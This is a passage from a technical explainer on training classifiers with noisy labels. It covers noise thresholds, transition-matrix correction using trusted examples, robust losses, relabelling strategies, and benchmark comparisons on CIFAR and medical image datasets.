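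*Label Noise* gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. It measures the signal at each input as the share of the true class's lead that survives the noise. If a clear photograph has the right label 60 percent of the time and its most common wrong label 30 percent of the time, the lead shrinks from 1 to 0.3, so the signal is 0.3. Where the noise changes the most probable class, the signal is zero. Let ε be the share of inputs where the signal is too weak. In the worst case, with K classes, every learner trained only on noisy data has an extra error of at least (1 − 1/K)ε, however much data it gets. Ignoring the noise is nearly optimal, because a learner that treats the labels as correct and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them has an extra error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data.

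That result covers only the worst case for a learner that knows nothing about the noise, and someone who knows the transition matrix can do much better. It also assumes the learner picks from a limited list of rules, so it isn't a reason to train a large network until it has memorised the training set.

The paper's practical recipe, which stays within that limit, is to fit a linear classifier to features from a model trained without the noisy labels. A linear classifier has little capacity to memorise. With features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the recipe ranked first in five of the six categories of the CIFAR-N challenge, which compares methods on human-labelled versions of CIFAR. On CIFAR-100N it scored 83.2 percent, against 73.8 for the best earlier method, ProMix. ProMix did better only on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, with 96.3 percent against 95.7. Much of the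 recipe's success is due to DINOv2's earlier training on a huge collection of other images.

Features that work well on everyday photographs may not suit other tasks. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, fitted a linear classifier to DINOv2 features of skin-lesion images in eight classes, the largest 54 times the size of the smallest. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, was 62.2 percent with clean labels and 40.9 percent with 40 percent uniform noise. The features separated the classes poorly even with clean labels, and class imbalance made the noise more harmful. In the full dataset of 25,331 images, noise at that rate would put the label "dermatofibroma" on about 1,400 images of other conditions and leave it on only about 140 of the 239 images that really show it.

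### Past the threshold, only outside information helps

Suppose 70 percent of cats are labelled "dog" and 70 percent of dogs are labelled "cat". A plain model that learns these labels perfectly gets every clear photograph wrong. Nobody can detect the problem from the photographs and labels alone, because they would look the same if the two names had been swapped and only 30 percent of the labels were wrong. Any method that uses only this dataset must give the same answers in both cases, so its answers are wrong in one of them.

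Knowing the flip rate settles it. Let p be the probability that a photograph shows a cat, and q the probability that its label is "cat". Then

q = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, so p = (0.7 − q)/0.4.

For a clear photo of a cat, the model learns q = 0.3, which gives p = 1. For a clear photo of a dog, it learns q = 0.7, which gives p = 0. Predicting from p instead of q raises clean accuracy from 0 to 100 percent without any new photos.

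At exactly 50 percent flips the equation becomes q = 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Every value of p fits, so neither the matrix nor more data of this kind can help. Close to 50 percent, recovery is possible but fragile, because the formula multiplies any error in q by 1/|1 − 2η|. That is 2.5 at 70 percent flips and 10 at 55 percent. (With three or more classes, pair-flip labels remain usable at 50 percent, as explained earlier, if the matrix is known.)

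A few trusted labels can show which flip rate is correct. If the rate is either 30 or 70 percent, checking whether most of 21 trusted labels match the given ones identifies the right rate 97 percent of the time. Methods that avoid trusted labels have to assume the answer instead. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) corrects labels using a noisy validation set, but it assumes that the true class has the largest entry in its row of the transition matrix, which excludes the 70 percent case.

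### Training through an estimated matrix

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, turned a small trusted set into a full correction:

1. Train a network on the untrusted labels.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each class and average its predicted probabilities. The average for true cats is the cat row of the transition matrix.
3. Train a new network, using the forward correction described earlier on the untrusted examples and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

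The second step averages the network's predicted probabilities instead of counting its predictions. With 30 percent of labels flipped, a good network still predicts "cat" for every cat, so counting its predictions would give a noise estimate of zero.

In the tests below, all wrong labels for a class went to one other class, and 5 percent of the training data was trusted. Each figure is the test error averaged over flip rates from 0 to 100 percent.

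| Task | No correction | Trusted examples only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 53.3% | 39.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 62.1% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| IMDB film reviews, 2 classes | 49.2% | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| SST film reviews, 2 classes | 50.2% | 45.4% | 24.9% |

Trusted examples help far more when used to estimate the noise than when used as training data. An older correction that estimated the noise matrix from noisy labels alone had an average error of 49.2 percent on IMDB, no better than using no correction. The two-class errors remain high partly because the average includes flip rates at and near 50 percent.

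On CIFAR-100, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one improved the average error by only about one point. Under uniform noise, the correction also cut the average CIFAR-10 error from 31.9 to 9.0 percent with 5 percent trusted data. It helped less when the labels came from a weak classifier that was right only 40 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. On that task, it cut the error from 27.1 to 21.9 percent with 5 percent trusted data, and from 28.3 to 26.9 percent with 1 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues take the low error without correction as a sign that these labels had little systematic bias.

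The method assumes that the noise depends only on the class, or at least that the label adds no information about the true class once the input is known. Errors confined to one kind of input, like the poodles labelled "cat", break the first assumption. For that case, *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) describes a tool that looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make a model trained on the changed data agree with the trusted examples. A person then checks the proposed changes. In a toy example with biased hiring records, two trusted cases were enough to flag suspect decisions. The published version of this tool needs simple models whose training has a single best solution.

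### Robust losses, correction and relabelling

| Approach | What it assumes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | Noise is close to uniform and below the threshold | Almost nothing | It may learn too slowly, or not at all |
| Loss correction | The matrix is right, and noise depends only on the class | An extra training run and, ideally, trusted labels | A wrong matrix teaches the wrong classes |
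| Relabelling by the model | The model is right more often than the labels it replaces | Extra training | It copies the model's mistakes into the data |
| Relabelling by people | They are more accurate than the given labels | Labour | They may share the original labellers' mistakes |

The simplest robust loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label. Like the unhinged loss described earlier, it keeps the same minimum under uniform noise below the threshold. This holds for any number of classes, because the losses for all K possible labels always add up to K − 1. The drawback is slow learning, because the gradient on the label's score has size p(1 − p). A new network with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 1 percent, so the gradient is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. Generalised cross-entropy is a common compromise between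 the two.

Toner and Storkey found that generalised cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and early stopping, scoring 72.7 percent against 59.5. But on a set of handwritten characters with feature-dependent noise, generalised cross-entropy never got above 16 percent on average, while ordinary cross-entropy scored about 91. Someone who tried only generalised cross-entropy on the handwritten characters might well conclude that the labels were unusable.

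*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) states that loss correction depends heavily on accurate noise estimates. For example, on the same character dataset, Toner and Storkey gave the correction a uniform noise matrix although the noise was not uniform, and it scored 71.0 percent after full training, 20 points below plain cross-entropy. Even with the true matrix, correction on CIFAR-10 scored 70.6 percent when stopped early and 54.4 percent after full training, a decline like the one Feng and colleagues found.

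Letting a collapsed model relabel its own data is the worst choice. The spam filter that calls every message legitimate would change the 400 correct "spam" labels and keep the 600 wrong ones, leaving no message labelled spam. A memorising model avoids this harm, but it changes almost no labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) estimates the transition matrix with a model trained only on examples judged to be clean, which helps as long as that judgement is sound.

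The best method has varied across recent comparisons. Yuan and colleagues tested several methods with 40 percent uniform label noise and used Label Wave to decide when to stop training each one. On CIFAR-10, the best was ELR, which penalises a network for abandoning its early predictions. It reached 90.5 percent accuracy, against 81.6 for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the best was SOP, which gives each example extra parameters to account for a wrong label. It reached 68.5 percent, against 51.0 for cross-entropy. CORES, which filters out examples with suspect labels, did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100.

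Li and Wang compared eight methods on fixed DINOv2 features. These are the balanced accuracies for four of them with 40 percent noise.

| Method | Skin lesions, uniform | Skin lesions, class-dependent | Blood cells, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45.4% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| ELR | 55.6% | 53.3% | 96.3% |
| Keep examples whose label matches a simple model's prediction | 51.9% | 56.7% | 94.6% |
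| Co-Teaching | 50.5% | 35.1% | 94.1% |

In Co-Teaching, two networks train each other on the examples with the lowest loss. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* points out that this relies on wrong labels being harder to fit than right ones. Rare classes are hard to fit too. On the skin images, Co-Teaching discarded them, and the final model recognised no examples of three conditions, one of them a cancer, while its overall accuracy was 68 percent. Co-Teaching worked well on the blood-cell data, where the classes are much closer in size.

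Li and Wang conclude that selecting examples by loss fails on fixed features, but in their own results it picked correctly labelled examples more reliably than matching predictions did. When both methods kept the same number of examples under uniform noise, 95 percent of those chosen by loss had correct labels, against 82 percent of those chosen by matching predictions. Under class-dependent noise the figures were 82 and 79 percent. The results better support watching for imbalance and checking every class separately. All the noise was artificial, so the ranking may not hold for real labelling errors.

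### Relabel 1,000 examples or collect more noisy ones?

Suppose a two-class dataset has 10,000 examples, 30 percent of them mislabelled at random. By the 1/M² rule, each label is worth 0.16 of a clean one, so the set is worth 1,600 clean labels. Carefully relabelling 1,000 random examples gives 1,000 clean labels plus 9,000 noisy ones worth 1,440, or 2,440 in total. Reaching the same total by adding noisy data would take 5,250 new examples. Relabelling is therefore cheaper if a careful label costs less than about five new noisy examples, including the cost of finding their inputs.

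| Dataset | Worth of one noisy label | New noisy examples that match 1,000 relabelled ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, 10% wrong | 0.64 | 560 |
| 10 classes, 20% wrong, uniform | 0.60 | 650 |
| 10 classes, 40% wrong, uniform | 0.31 | 2,240 |
| 2 classes, 30% wrong | 0.16 | 5,250 |
| 2 classes, 40% wrong | 0.04 | 24,000 |
| 2 classes, 50% wrong | 0 | No number is enough |

These figures hold only if training gives the careful labels more weight, 2.5 times as much in the 30 percent case. With equal weights, the 10,000 examples are worth only 2,116 clean labels, and adding 3,225 new noisy examples would help as much as the careful labels do.

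Choosing which examples to relabel matters more than the weights. If a good ranking finds 1,000 examples of which 900 are mislabelled, correcting them leaves 2,100 wrong labels among the other 9,000. The dataset is then worth about 3,560 clean labels, and matching that without relabelling would take 12,250 new noisy examples. The ranking missed the remaining errors, so they may be less random and do more harm than this calculation assumes.

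Where measured values exist, they can replace the rule. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, reaching 78 percent accuracy took about 442 clean rows, or about 1,413 rows with 20 percent of labels wrong at random. A noisy row was worth roughly 0.31 of a clean one at that size and 0.39 on the full dataset. At those rates, relabelling 1,000 rows helps about as much as adding 1,600 to 2,200 new noisy ones.

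The best choice of labels also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that budgets up to 64 dollars were best spent entirely on cheap, weak labels, and budgets above 1,024 dollars entirely on good ones. For some budgets in between, a mixture was best. These amounts depend on the paper's prices and tasks. The pattern makes sense because extra weak labels stop helping once the model has learned all it can from them, which happens sooner when their errors are systematic.

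When several people can label the same example, giving every example the same number of labels wastes some of their effort. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes two alternatives. One collects labels for an example until confidence in the combined answer passes a set level. The other gives every example one label, then uses the rest of the labelling budget to get more labels for the most uncertain examples.

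Either way, the first few hundred careful labels should go to randomly chosen examples, and some of those examples should be kept out of training. These labels show whether any class is past its threshold. If one is, buying more of the same noisy labels would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.
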